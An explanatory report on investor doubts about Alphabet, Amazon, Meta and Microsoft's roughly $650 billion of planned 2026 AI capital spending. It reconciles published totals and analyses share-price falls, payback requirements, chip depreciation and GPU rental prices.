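# Investor doubts about Big Tech's $650 billion of AI spending in 2026

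## The spending plans and the fall in share prices

In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in total that year, mostly on data centers and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Many investors doubted that the spending would earn an adequate return and sold their shares. By 27 March, Microsoft's shares had fallen about 34% since late October 2025 and Meta's about 29%. Shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had lost close to a fifth of their value. A war in Iran and problems specific to each company also pushed prices down in those months, so the fall cannot be attributed to doubts about AI alone.

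### The companies and what they are buying

Alphabet owns Google and YouTube. Amazon runs its online store and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, a business known as cloud computing. Microsoft sells Windows and Office and also has a cloud business, Azure, as Alphabet has Google Cloud. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Advertising brought in $196 billion of its $201 billion of revenue in 2025 (Meta, 2026), so it has to recover the cost of its data centers mainly through better advertising and new products, rather than by renting out computing power. Investors call all four companies hyperscalers, meaning that they run very large data centers. With Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, they make up the Magnificent Seven, a nickname for the stocks that led the market upward from 2023.

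The $650 billion is capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A company pays the cash immediately or nearly so, but deducts the cost from profit gradually over the asset's useful life, the number of years it assumes it will use the asset. Each year's deduction is called depreciation. For example, Microsoft told analysts on a conference call on 28 January 2026 that its capex in the last three months of 2025 was $37.5 billion, and that roughly two-thirds went on short-lived equipment, chiefly processors. Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years, so $25 billion of such equipment reduces profit by a little over $4 billion a year for six years. The remaining third went on assets, such as data center sites, that Microsoft expects to support revenue for 15 years or more.

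Capital spending lowers free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus that spending, much sooner than it lowers profit. Amazon's net income rose from $59.2 billion to $77.7 billion in 2025, while its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion, according to Amazon (2026).

*Stimulus* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg article, says the money buys new data centers and the AI chips, networking cables and backup generators inside them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that most of the company's capex would go into computing capacity for Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into meeting demand from cloud customers. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said in Angelo's (2026) *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* that the shortage had moved from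 chips to energy and then to the shells of the buildings.

Spending on this scale has few precedents. Bloomberg compared the four budgets with those of 21 large American companies, including the biggest carmakers, railroads, defense contractors and wireless carriers, as well as Exxon Mobil, Intel and Walmart. Those 21 expected to spend a combined $180 billion in 2026, less than Amazon alone planned to spend. A decade earlier, the four hyperscalers together spent $31 billion a year, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

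### Adding up the $650 billion

Three of the four companies issued guidance (public forecasts) for their capital expenditure in calendar year 2026. Meta forecast $115–135 billion on 28 January. On 4 February Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced $175–185 billion, which he tied to customer demand in the *Q4 earnings call*. The next day Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced about $200 billion. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the three forecasts total about $505 billion.

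Microsoft's spending for the year is harder to calculate because its fiscal year runs from July to June and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave guidance on capex only for the next quarter. She said it would fall somewhat from the $37.5 billion just reported. Microsoft had spent nearly $35 billion in the quarter before that, as Gizmodo noted in November, so the two quarters came to about $72 billion, a pace of about $145 billion a year. Adding this to the $505 billion gives $650 billion, the total in Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The match suggests, but does not prove, that Bloomberg calculated its total in roughly this way.

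The table compares the plans with spending in earlier years, in billions of dollars. Alphabet's past figures come from Fortune (2026), and Amazon's and Meta's come from their own accounts. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the Financial Times, as reported in Oninvest's *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety*. Microsoft's past figures are those totals minus the other three companies' spending.

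| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Middle of the plan | Rise on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 175–185 | 180 | 97% |
| Amazon | 83.0 | 131.8 | about 200 | 200 | 52% |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 115–135 | 125 | 73% |
| Microsoft | about 70 | about 115 | none for the calendar year | about 145 | about 26% |
| Total | 245 | 410 | | 650 | 59% |

Microsoft's 26% is modest because the method doubles its spending in the last two quarters, which assumes that spending stops growing. If spending kept growing, the February total was too low.

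### Why reports range from $600 billion to $700 billion

In February, the financial press reported at least four totals for the same spending announcements. A Reuters report, published by The Financial Express as *Big Tech's $600 billion spending plans exacerbate investors' AI headache* (2026), gave $600 billion. Angelo gave a little over $630 billion, Bloomberg $650 billion and the Financial Times $660 billion.

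Most of the difference between the published totals depends on whether one takes the bottom, middle or top of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges, and which year one uses for Microsoft. The choice within the ranges changes the sum by up to $30 billion. For Microsoft, analysts expected almost $105 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2026, according to the Bloomberg text in *Stimulus*, while a calendar-year estimate is about $145 billion. Different combinations of these choices give sums close to every published total, although the outlets may have calculated theirs differently.

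| Ranges taken at | Microsoft counted as | Sum ($ billion) | Nearest published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 105 (fiscal year) | 595 | 600 |
| Top | 105 (fiscal year) | 625 | 630 |
| Middle | 145 (calendar year) | 650 | 650 |
| Top | 145 (calendar year) | 665 | 660 |

The $105 billion figure looks odd because Microsoft had already spent $72 billion in the first half of that fiscal year, which would leave only $33 billion for the second half. The explanation is probably finance leases, which are long rental contracts that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Microsoft includes them in its headline capex, which was $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That total included $6.7 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data center sites, while cash paid for property and equipment was $29.9 billion. A forecast that counts only cash would therefore give a much smaller yearly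 figure.

Each company defines capital expenditure slightly differently, so the sum of the four headline figures combines slightly different measures. Meta's figure includes the principal it repays on finance leases, $2.5 billion in 2025. Amazon's cash flow statement puts purchases of property and equipment at $131.8 billion and lists leased assets separately. In 2025 those assets came to $2.9 billion under finance leases and $19.9 billion under operating leases, which are ordinary rentals.

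The base year has the same problem. Axios, citing Bloomberg's calculations, gives $359 billion for 2025, which would make the planned rise 81%, not the 60% in Bloomberg's own article. Subtracting the other three companies' spending leaves about $64 billion for Microsoft. That cannot be its total for calendar 2025 with leases included, because Microsoft spent more than that in the second half of the year alone. It is more likely the figure for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The Financial Times's total of $410 billion is the safer base for comparison, because it leaves about $115 billion for Microsoft, which fits the quarterly reports far better.

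Totals near $700 billion differ from the February figures mostly because they reflect newer plans, not a different way of counting. *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (Goldman, 2026) dates from 30 April, after another round of quarterly results. In early May the bank Goldman Sachs also expected $700 billion, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026). The Financial Times later arrived at $745 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*.

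Some of the $650 billion is for things other than AI. Jassy described Amazon's $200 billion as spending "across Amazon" and named robotics and low-orbit satellites alongside AI and chips. On the earnings call, he said the money would go "predominantly" to AWS, for AI and ordinary cloud work, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. Microsoft's capex also covers replacing worn-out servers and networking equipment. These statements include no figure for the non-AI spending, so $650 billion is best read as an upper limit on the four companies' planned AI capex at that date.

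The choice between $600 billion and $660 billion hardly matters for the investor's question, because either would be a large increase. Spending was $410 billion in 2025, up about two-thirds from 2024, and would rise another 46% at the lower figure or 61% at the higher one.

### How the market took the plans in February

Alphabet and Amazon both planned to spend far more than analysts had expected. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) gives the average forecast for Alphabet's capex as $119.5 billion, about $60 billion below the middle of the company's new range. CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* gives Wall Street's forecast for Amazon as $160 billion, while the Financial Times reported that Amazon's plan exceeded expectations by $50 billion, which implies a forecast of $150 billion.

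Alphabet's shares closed only 0.6% lower on 5 February, while Amazon's fell 11% that evening in thin after-hours trading. Reuters reported Amazon down 7% and Alphabet down 3% in the regular session on Friday, 6 February. Nvidia, which stands to gain revenue from the spending, was up 7% the same day.

Although Alphabet's spending plan was the bigger surprise, Amazon's shares fell further, probably for two reasons. Google Cloud's revenue had just grown 48% from a year earlier, against 24% for AWS, so Alphabet had more to show for its spending. Amazon was also less able to fund its plan from its own cash. Its operations generated $139.5 billion in 2025, about $60 billion less than the capex it was now planning.

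A week earlier, Meta had announced that its capex might rise by as much as 87%, but its shares rose 10% the next day because it also forecast its fastest quarterly revenue growth in more than four years, as The Star's *Microsoft’s US$381bil rout exposes dark side of the AI binge* (2026) reported. Microsoft reported its results the same evening, and its shares fell sharply. At that point investors were still willing to accept enormous spending if revenue growth came with it. By mid-February, however, Meta had lost 13% from its post-earnings high, Amazon and Microsoft had each fallen more than 16% since 28 January, and the four companies together had lost nearly $1.5 trillion of market value, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*.

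Investors' attitudes had changed. In 2025 the four companies had raised their capex by about two-thirds, and a Bloomberg index of the Magnificent Seven still gained 25%. Worries about a bubble were common at the time but did little to stop the rally. Carlota Estragues Lopez, a strategist at the wealth manager St. James's Place, told Reuters in February that investors were now far more cautious about headlines that would once have sent shares to new highs.

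Share prices fell partly because the planned spending would leave little operating cash flow for dividends and share buybacks. When capex takes a modest share of a company's cash, shareholders can treat it as an investment that may pay off later and still receive both. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, a chief investment officer at UBS Wealth Management, calculated that capex at the new level would absorb almost 100% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, compared with a ten-year average of 40%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, summed up the shareholders' complaint for Angelo: "you're taking all your cash and all your cash flow and investing it." Meta bought back no shares in the last quarter of 2025.

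Investors had also become less patient about when the spending would pay off. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at Ameriprise, said they had been comfortable as long as the payoff came at some point in the future. "Now they want to know more immediately when the payback will come," he told Bloomberg, and he saw no clear answer. The Financial Times calculated that the big technology companies' combined revenue had grown 14%, to $1.6 trillion. That is about $200 billion of extra revenue from all their businesses, and they planned to increase capital spending by $240 billion the following year. Share prices already reflected expectations of considerable success. Meta's shares had risen nearly 450% between the end of 2022 and the start of 2026, and Alphabet's more than 250%. Andrew Wells of the investment firm SanJac Alpha thought the market had priced in many years of future earnings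 without allowing for the risk.

The companies answered that customers were waiting. Hood said demand for Microsoft's computing capacity exceeded supply. Pichai pointed to Google Cloud's backlog (signed contracts not yet fulfilled), which had grown 55% in one quarter to $240 billion. Jassy denied that Amazon was chasing sales without regard to profit, which he called a "quixotic top-line grab." Luria himself thought construction was keeping pace with demand, and Thill argued a company that built too much could always sell the surplus to other buyers, including governments.

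These are serious points, and the shortage of capacity was real, but a shortage in 2026 is little guide to prices in 2030. On the January call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, raised with Hood that Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while its contracted business runs for about two and a half years on average. Investors could not see who would pay for the remaining years, or how much. Thill's reassurance is also weaker than it sounds, because one hyperscaler that overbuilds can sell its excess capacity, but if all four overbuild together, they will be selling into a glut.

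Investors were also selling shares in software companies, insurance brokers and wealth managers because they expected AI to take their business. That fear and the doubts about AI spending can both be justified, because a technology can ruin old businesses while competition among its suppliers passes most of the gain to customers. Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management arm, called the two worries contradictory, arguing that AI could not be both a ruinous investment and an unstoppable competitor. The overlap makes it harder to tell which worry moved share prices in February, particularly for Microsoft, which sells software as well as building data centers.

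### From the October peak to the March correction

In market commentary, a correction is a fall of at least 10% but less than 20% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of 20% or more. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell into a correction five months after its record high.

- 29 October 2025: the Nasdaq 100 peaked.
- 18 November 2025: Fortune (2025) reported on Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers. A record share said that companies were overinvesting, and 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely-but-severe risk to markets.
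- 28–29 January 2026: Microsoft and Meta published results. Microsoft's shares fell and Meta's rose.
- 4–5 February: Alphabet and Amazon announced their capex plans. On the 5th, MEXC's *NVIDIA stock sinks into a bear market* (2026) put Nvidia roughly 20% below its record highs. Nvidia rebounded the next day.
- 10 February: UBS cut its rating of technology stocks from attractive to neutral, partly because it thought the pace of capex unsustainable.
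- 28 February: the war in Iran began. Oil prices rose, and so did expectations for interest rates.
- Mid-March: Bloomberg's index of the Magnificent Seven closed more than 10% below its October record, as Roytburg (2026), in *The Iran war turned Mag 7 stocks into dip-buying bait*, noted.
- 27 March: the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.9% to 23,132.77, more than 11% below its peak. It was the index's first correction since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (2026).
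- 30 March: Nvidia fell to about $165, just past the line for a bear market.

### What the headline percentages measure

The best-known figures for the fall in share prices, 34% for Microsoft and 29% for Meta, appear in Deep News' *Nasdaq 100 Enters Technical Correction as Tech Giants Drive Index Down*, a retelling of Bloomberg's report. Both figures measure the fall from 29 October 2025, when the index peaked, whether or not the individual share peaked that day. They use prices from during trading on 27 March 2026, when the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.22%, rather than closing prices. The index fell further by the close.

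Roytburg's article, dated 29 March, gives smaller falls of about 32% for Microsoft "from its October peak" and about 25% for Meta. For Microsoft, the article must have used an end price about 3% higher, which suggests a price from slightly earlier in the week. The starting price can't explain the smaller fall, because Microsoft's October peak was at least as high as its price on 29 October.

For Meta, either the end price would have to be nearly 6% higher or the starting date would have to be later. A later start is possible, because Meta's shares dropped on 30 October, one day after the index peaked, and a measurement starting after that drop would exclude it. Measuring from a 52-week high would instead make the fall larger. If that high was 5% above Meta's price on 29 October, a March price 29% below the 29 October price would be about 32% below the high.

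Of the three, only Nvidia's fall can be checked against published prices, and those come from two cryptocurrency sites, which are not the most reliable sources. MEXC gives a record of $207 in October and a close of $167.52 on 27 March, a fall of 19.1%. That roughly matches the 18% that Deep News recorded earlier that day. BeInCrypto gives $165 for 30 March, a fall of 20.3%, which put Nvidia about 60 cents below the bear-market threshold of $165.60. A fall measured from the highest price reached during a trading day, rather than from the highest close, reaches 20% sooner, which may be why MEXC announced a bear market on 5 February.

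Deep News also reports that the Nasdaq 100's forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by the earnings analysts expect over the next 12 months, fell from 28 at the October peak to 21 in late March. The ratio fell by a quarter while the index lost only 11%, so expected earnings must have risen by about 19%. Some of that increase is automatic, since the 12-month window had moved forward by five months. Even so, analysts had not become pessimistic about the coming year's profits, but investors were paying less for each dollar of those profits.

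## How much revenue the spending must earn

A data center pays off if customers spend enough on its services before the equipment loses its value. In early 2026 investors knew what the four companies planned to buy, but not how much AI revenue the purchases would bring. On 13 March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported that analysts could not yet connect AI investment with appreciable returns. A rough estimate of the required revenue is easy to make, but it depends heavily on how many years the chips continue to generate revenue.

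### The payback condition

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose a simple test of whether a hyperscaler's AI investment pays for itself. AI revenue in a given year must cover that year's share of the purchase price, the cost of running the equipment and a return on the money invested:

AI Revenueₜ ≥ CapExₜ ÷ L + Opexₜ + r × Kₜ

- AI Revenueₜ is what customers pay for AI services in year t.
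- CapExₜ is capital expenditure on AI infrastructure in that year.
- L is the infrastructure's useful life in years, so CapExₜ ÷ L is one year's depreciation on those purchases.
- Opexₜ is operating costs, including power, cooling, networking, labor and maintenance.
- Kₜ is invested capital, the money tied up in the assets.
- r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that shareholders and lenders require.

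The last term, r × Kₜ, is easy to overlook because companies report interest on debt as a cost, but not the return shareholders expect. If a data center earns back only its purchase price and running costs, its owner reports no loss, but shareholders earn nothing for tying up their money for years.

Suppose the hyperscalers buy $650 billion of AI equipment at once, use it for five years, need a 10% return and spend $65 billion a year on running it. Their first-year revenue must then cover $130 billion of depreciation, a $65 billion return and $65 billion of running costs, for a total of $260 billion. The $650 billion comes from the companies' plans, and the other inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration. The table shows how the required revenue, in billions of dollars, changes with the equipment's useful life.

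| Useful life | Depreciation | Operating costs | Required return | Revenue needed in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 217 | 65 | 65 | 347 |
| 5 years | 130 | 65 | 65 | 260 |
| 6 years | 108 | 65 | 65 | 238 |

With a five-year life, the required revenue falls by $13 billion each year, because the owners recover $130 billion of their capital annually and need a return only on the rest. It reaches $208 billion in the fifth year. The total over five years is $1.17 trillion, or 1.8 times the purchase price.

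The required revenue is also sensitive to operating costs. Spending $65 billion to earn $260 billion leaves a 75% margin to cover depreciation and the required return. If the margin were 50%, the first-year revenue needed on the $650 billion of capex would rise to $390 billion, a bigger increase than cutting the useful life to three years would cause. Dubach, in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, makes a similar calculation for Alphabet with a 70% margin. On $90 billion of capex, five-year depreciation and a 10% return come to $27 billion a year, which takes roughly $40 billion of revenue to cover.

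### Correcting the example

The $260 billion figure is calculated as if every dollar bought short-lived AI equipment in a single year. Each part of that simplification needs correcting.

Buildings last much longer than chips. If all four companies had Microsoft's mix, with about a third of the money in assets lasting 15 years, annual depreciation would be $101 billion instead of $130 billion. *Hyperscaler AI Capex*, an unsigned analysis, puts 70% into servers with a five-year life and 30% into buildings with a 20-year life, which also gives about $101 billion.

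In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) cite a projection that about 75% of capital spending at the four companies and Oracle, another cloud provider, goes to AI.

Counting earlier purchases raises the required revenue again. The term CapExₜ ÷ L covers only one year's purchases, but the chips the companies bought in 2024 and 2025 also have to earn back their cost, so the calculation needs to include depreciation on all equipment still in use. The next table applies the corrections one after another, in billions of dollars, with operating costs at 10% of the purchase price throughout.

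| What the calculation includes | Servers last 5 years | Servers last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| All $650 billion as short-lived equipment | 260 | 347 |
| One-third in assets lasting 15 years | 231 | 289 |
| Only the 75% that goes to AI | 173 | 217 |
| AI purchases from 2024 and 2025 as well | 338 | 419 |

The last row probably overstates the requirement somewhat, because AI's share of capex was likely lower in 2024 and 2025. With a share of 50% in those two years, the five-year figure is $283 billion. These amounts apply to 2027, the first full year in which all the equipment could be running. For 2026, counting only purchases from 2024 and 2025, the same method gives $115 billion to $172 billion, plus an amount for equipment that begins operating during the year.

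The revenue that the companies need from AI grows with each new budget. JPMorgan's analysts expected hyperscaler capex to pass $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). If 75% of that goes to AI, the companies would need about $615 billion of AI revenue in 2028. The required revenue would fall if they stopped spending, but while they continue, their actual revenue has to catch up with a rising requirement.

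### Published estimates of the revenue required

The three best-known estimates of the required revenue range from $650 billion to $2 trillion. They measure different things, and two are yearly amounts while the third covers the whole life of the equipment.

In November 2025, JPMorgan calculated that a 10% return on its modeled AI investments through 2030 would require about $650 billion in revenue a year "into perpetuity," as quoted by Tom's Hardware. This annual revenue figure is separate from the hyperscalers' capex plans for 2026, which added up to the same number about three months later. J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the revenue estimate in January 2026, equating it to $35 a month from every iPhone user. At the time, it expected the hyperscalers to spend only $533 billion on capex in 2026.

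JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year looks low as an estimate of total revenue. The bank forecast a little over $5 trillion of AI investment through 2030. A 10% return on that is about $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion a year for running the data centers and replacing what wears out. Depreciation alone would be $250 billion a year even if every asset lasted 20 years. The bank was probably counting something closer to revenue after running costs, or treating replacement chips as separate investments. In June 2026 it raised its investment forecast from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, and a proportional increase would bring the $650 billion to about $700 billion.

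*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, estimates that building data centers for the computing demand expected by 2030 would cost about $500 billion a year. At the ratio of capex to revenue that cloud companies can sustain, that spending would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Bain calculated that revenue would fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, which it put at about 20% of sales, marketing, customer support and research budgets.

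Under Bain's ratio, capex can take about a quarter of revenue, and the rest covers staff, power, other costs and profit. $650 billion of capex therefore needs $2.6 trillion of revenue. The four hyperscalers spent close to a quarter of their revenue on capex in 2025, but their 2026 plans came to about 40% of their 2025 revenue. Bain's method is better for judging whether companies can keep spending at this pace than whether a particular data center earns back its cost.

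David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has published the longest-running estimate. In *AI's $600B Question*, from June 2024, Cahn doubled Nvidia's annualized revenue because chips make up about half the cost of a data center. Cahn then doubled the result to allow for a 50% gross margin at the company that buys the computing power and sells AI products, which brought the total to $600 billion. Two years later, Cahn (2026) used the same method in *AI's $1.5T Question* and reached $1.5 trillion. As a check, Cahn doubled the roughly $750 billion that forecasters then expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026, which gives about the same figure.

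Cahn's $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's capex must generate over its lifetime, or $300 billion a year if spread over five years. The payback condition also gives $300 billion for the first year when applied to $750 billion of equipment under the first example's assumptions. The exact match is a coincidence, because Cahn includes the AI product company's margin and makes no separate charge for the cost of capital. Cahn put the lifetime requirement for all capex since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 at about $3 trillion.

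| Estimate | Investment | Revenue required | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | A little over $5 trillion through 2030 | $650 billion every year | 10% return |
| Bain, September 2025 | $500 billion a year | $2 trillion every year | Capex is about a quarter of revenue |
| Cahn, July 2026 | About $750 billion in one year | $1.5 trillion over the assets' life | 50% margin |

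### How long the companies say their chips last

Before the AI boom, the large cloud companies began assuming their servers would last longer. DSHR (2025), a technology blog, quotes a press account of the changes. Amazon later reversed part of its change.

| Company | Earlier assumption | Assumption after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years, from 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years, from 2023 |
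| Amazon | 5 years | 6 years, from 2024, then 5 for some servers from January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 years | 5.5 years, from January 2025 |
| Oracle | 5 years | 6 years, from 2024 |

In January 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some servers and networking equipment, while Meta extended that of its servers. Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation and cut its net income by $1.0 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon attributed both decisions to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server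 Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

The two companies may use their servers differently, so they could both be right. But Amazon rents servers to a wide range of customers and has plenty of evidence about which equipment they still want. Its decision had little effect on its profit, but it was a reason to doubt that six years would suit AI hardware.

### Burry's charge and Nvidia's reply

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made the dispute widely known in November 2025. He accused the hyperscalers of inflating their earnings by assuming unrealistically long lives for their chips, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era." He argued that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years, so companies buying more of them should not be assuming longer useful lives. Burry estimated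 that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, the Albany Advertiser reported. Oracle's profits could be overstated by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

Burry's estimate works out at about $59 billion a year, and the 2026 spending plans increased the potential effect. If two-thirds of the $650 billion goes on servers, depreciation on that one year's purchases would be $72 billion a year over a six-year life, or $144 billion a year over a three-year life.

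This evidence is not enough to call the longer depreciation periods fraud. Companies must estimate how long their equipment will last, and these companies disclosed both their estimates and the effects of changing them. Assuming a longer life also doesn't change total depreciation, but only moves part of it to later years. That can still mislead investors while spending is growing quickly, because the depreciation postponed on each year's larger purchases exceeds the postponed depreciation coming due on earlier ones.

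Nvidia answered in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its customers depreciate graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, over four to six years because that is how long they use them, The American Bazaar reported. It added that A100 chips, released in 2020, were still running at high utilization. In the memo, quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, Nvidia attributed some companies' longer estimates to chips staying profitable for longer than expected, often six years or more. Burry stood by the analysis. Nvidia benefits if customers believe its chips last, and Burry is known for betting on falling prices, so evidence from chip owners and renters is more useful than either side's claims.

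### When an old chip stops being worth running

Chips rarely wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. At one American supercomputing center, technicians replaced only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The widely circulated failure rate of about 9% a year comes from counting interruptions to a Meta training run, most of which did not require a new chip.

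Obsolescence is the harder problem. Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, argued in April 2026 that AI hardware reaches the end of its economic life in about three years, meaning that its revenue no longer covers depreciation, operating costs and the cost of capital. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) gives his figures for the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before its Blackwell generation. An H100 earned $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

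Brightman argues that data centers are short of electricity and that each generation of chips does far more computing per watt. An owner with a fixed power supply can therefore earn more by replacing old chips, even if they still work. Brightman estimates that only about a third of AI capex adds capacity and that the rest replaces what the companies already had.

These figures do not show that buying an H100 was a mistake. A profit of $36,000 at a return of 137% implies that the chip's remaining cost was about $26,000, so one year's profit more than covered it. Even if a chip makes a loss after depreciation, the owner has already paid for it and gains by keeping it on as long as it brings in more than it costs to run and nothing better could use the same space and power. Amazon's Andy Jassy still gave a useful life of five to six years for the company's chips, servers and networking equipment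 in his 2026 letter to shareholders.

Old chips can also be hard to replace. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* lists power shortages and older buildings among the reasons these chips remain profitable. Brightman expects power shortages to have nearly the opposite effect. According to Fortune (2025), the research firm Alpine Macro noted that Google was still fully using seven- to eight-year-old AI chips of its own design. Alpine Macro also estimated that better software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at its release.

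Demand for old chips depends partly on the models people choose. Ornn's September 2026 paper, *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, compared 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with eight closed ones. After adjusting for ability, it found that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn, which operates a market for computing power, argues that demand for open models can keep older GPUs useful after newer ones arrive.

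### What rental prices showed in 2026

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what an old chip can earn. Rents for the H100, which went on sale in 2022, had risen by 2026. They should have collapsed by then if three-year-old chips were nearly worthless.

Nvidia reports that rents under one-year contracts climbed from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median price without a long-term contract rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 between October and June. These figures come from a post promoting Nvidia's new financing partnerships, but other sources found similar prices. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's H100 price as $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. The newer B200 cost $6.75. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an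 index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

These measures cover different sellers and contracts, so they do not form a single price series, but each was above the prices of October 2025. An H100 rented around the clock at $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000 a year before running costs. That is strong evidence against a three-year life for the chips bought in 2022 and 2023. It also contradicts the warning in Cahn's 2024 essay that the market was overestimating how well H100s would hold their value after three to four years.

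H100 rental prices are weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026. Companies were renting H100s partly because they could not get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and prices moved between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within 30 days. If supply catches up, the hyperscalers will rent out far more aging chips than they do now, which would probably push rents down. Nvidia may cover part of the risk that chips lose value, for up to 25% of a financing project, which suggests that some lenders may want protection.

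Five years therefore looks like a reasonable central assumption, with three years as a test of what happens in a glut. Zeoli identifies a separate problem that would remain even if six years proved correct. Companies spread a GPU's cost evenly over its life, but it earns most of its revenue early. If a chip earns 30% of its lifetime revenue in the first year, a six-year schedule charges only 17% of its cost to that year. This makes profits look too high at first and too low later. The effect is strongest when most of a company's chips are new.

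### AI revenue in March and July 2026

Most public revenue figures for AI companies are annualized, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualized revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced $14 billion in February 2026. Investors in March therefore knew of at least $34 billion in annualized revenue at the two largest independent AI laboratories, about 20–30% of the $115–172 billion that the corrected example requires for 2026.

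By July, the two laboratories' combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Skilled forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Cahn cited a rumored $60 billion for Anthropic alone and thought that AI coding had made it clearer how data centers could earn back their cost. Revenue had roughly tripled in five months, growing much faster than capex.

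The $100 billion was an annualized figure based on one month's revenue, and the laboratories had received far less than that so far. If annualized revenue grew at a steady rate from $34 billion in February to $100 billion in July, customers paid them about $25 billion over those five months. Investors comparing revenue with a full year's costs need to use the amount actually received, although the latest annualized figure is a better guide to the following year's revenue.

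Like the laboratories, cloud companies sell AI. J.P. Morgan Asset Management put growth in cloud revenue at more than 25% in the latest results available in January. Some of that growth came from ordinary computing, which is hard to separate from AI because customers who run AI also buy more standard cloud services, as S&P Global noted. Wang and Chen point out that companies often do not report AI revenue separately. Meta's gains from better advertising are even harder to isolate.

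Adding the laboratories' revenue to the cloud companies' AI revenue would count some money twice. Suppose a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for computing power. Together the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the customer has spent only $100. Cahn's estimate measures what final customers pay, so it should count the $100. The payback condition applies to the companies that own the data centers, so it should count the $60 that Amazon receives, plus revenue from any AI services Amazon sells directly.

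Cloud revenue from AI laboratories can also exceed what the laboratories' own customers pay. If a laboratory collects $100 from customers but spends $150 on computing, its investors pay the other $50. The cloud company may meet its payback condition that year, but continuing to meet it depends on investors funding the laboratory. Sales to laboratories are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting return than sales to businesses that pay out of their own earnings.

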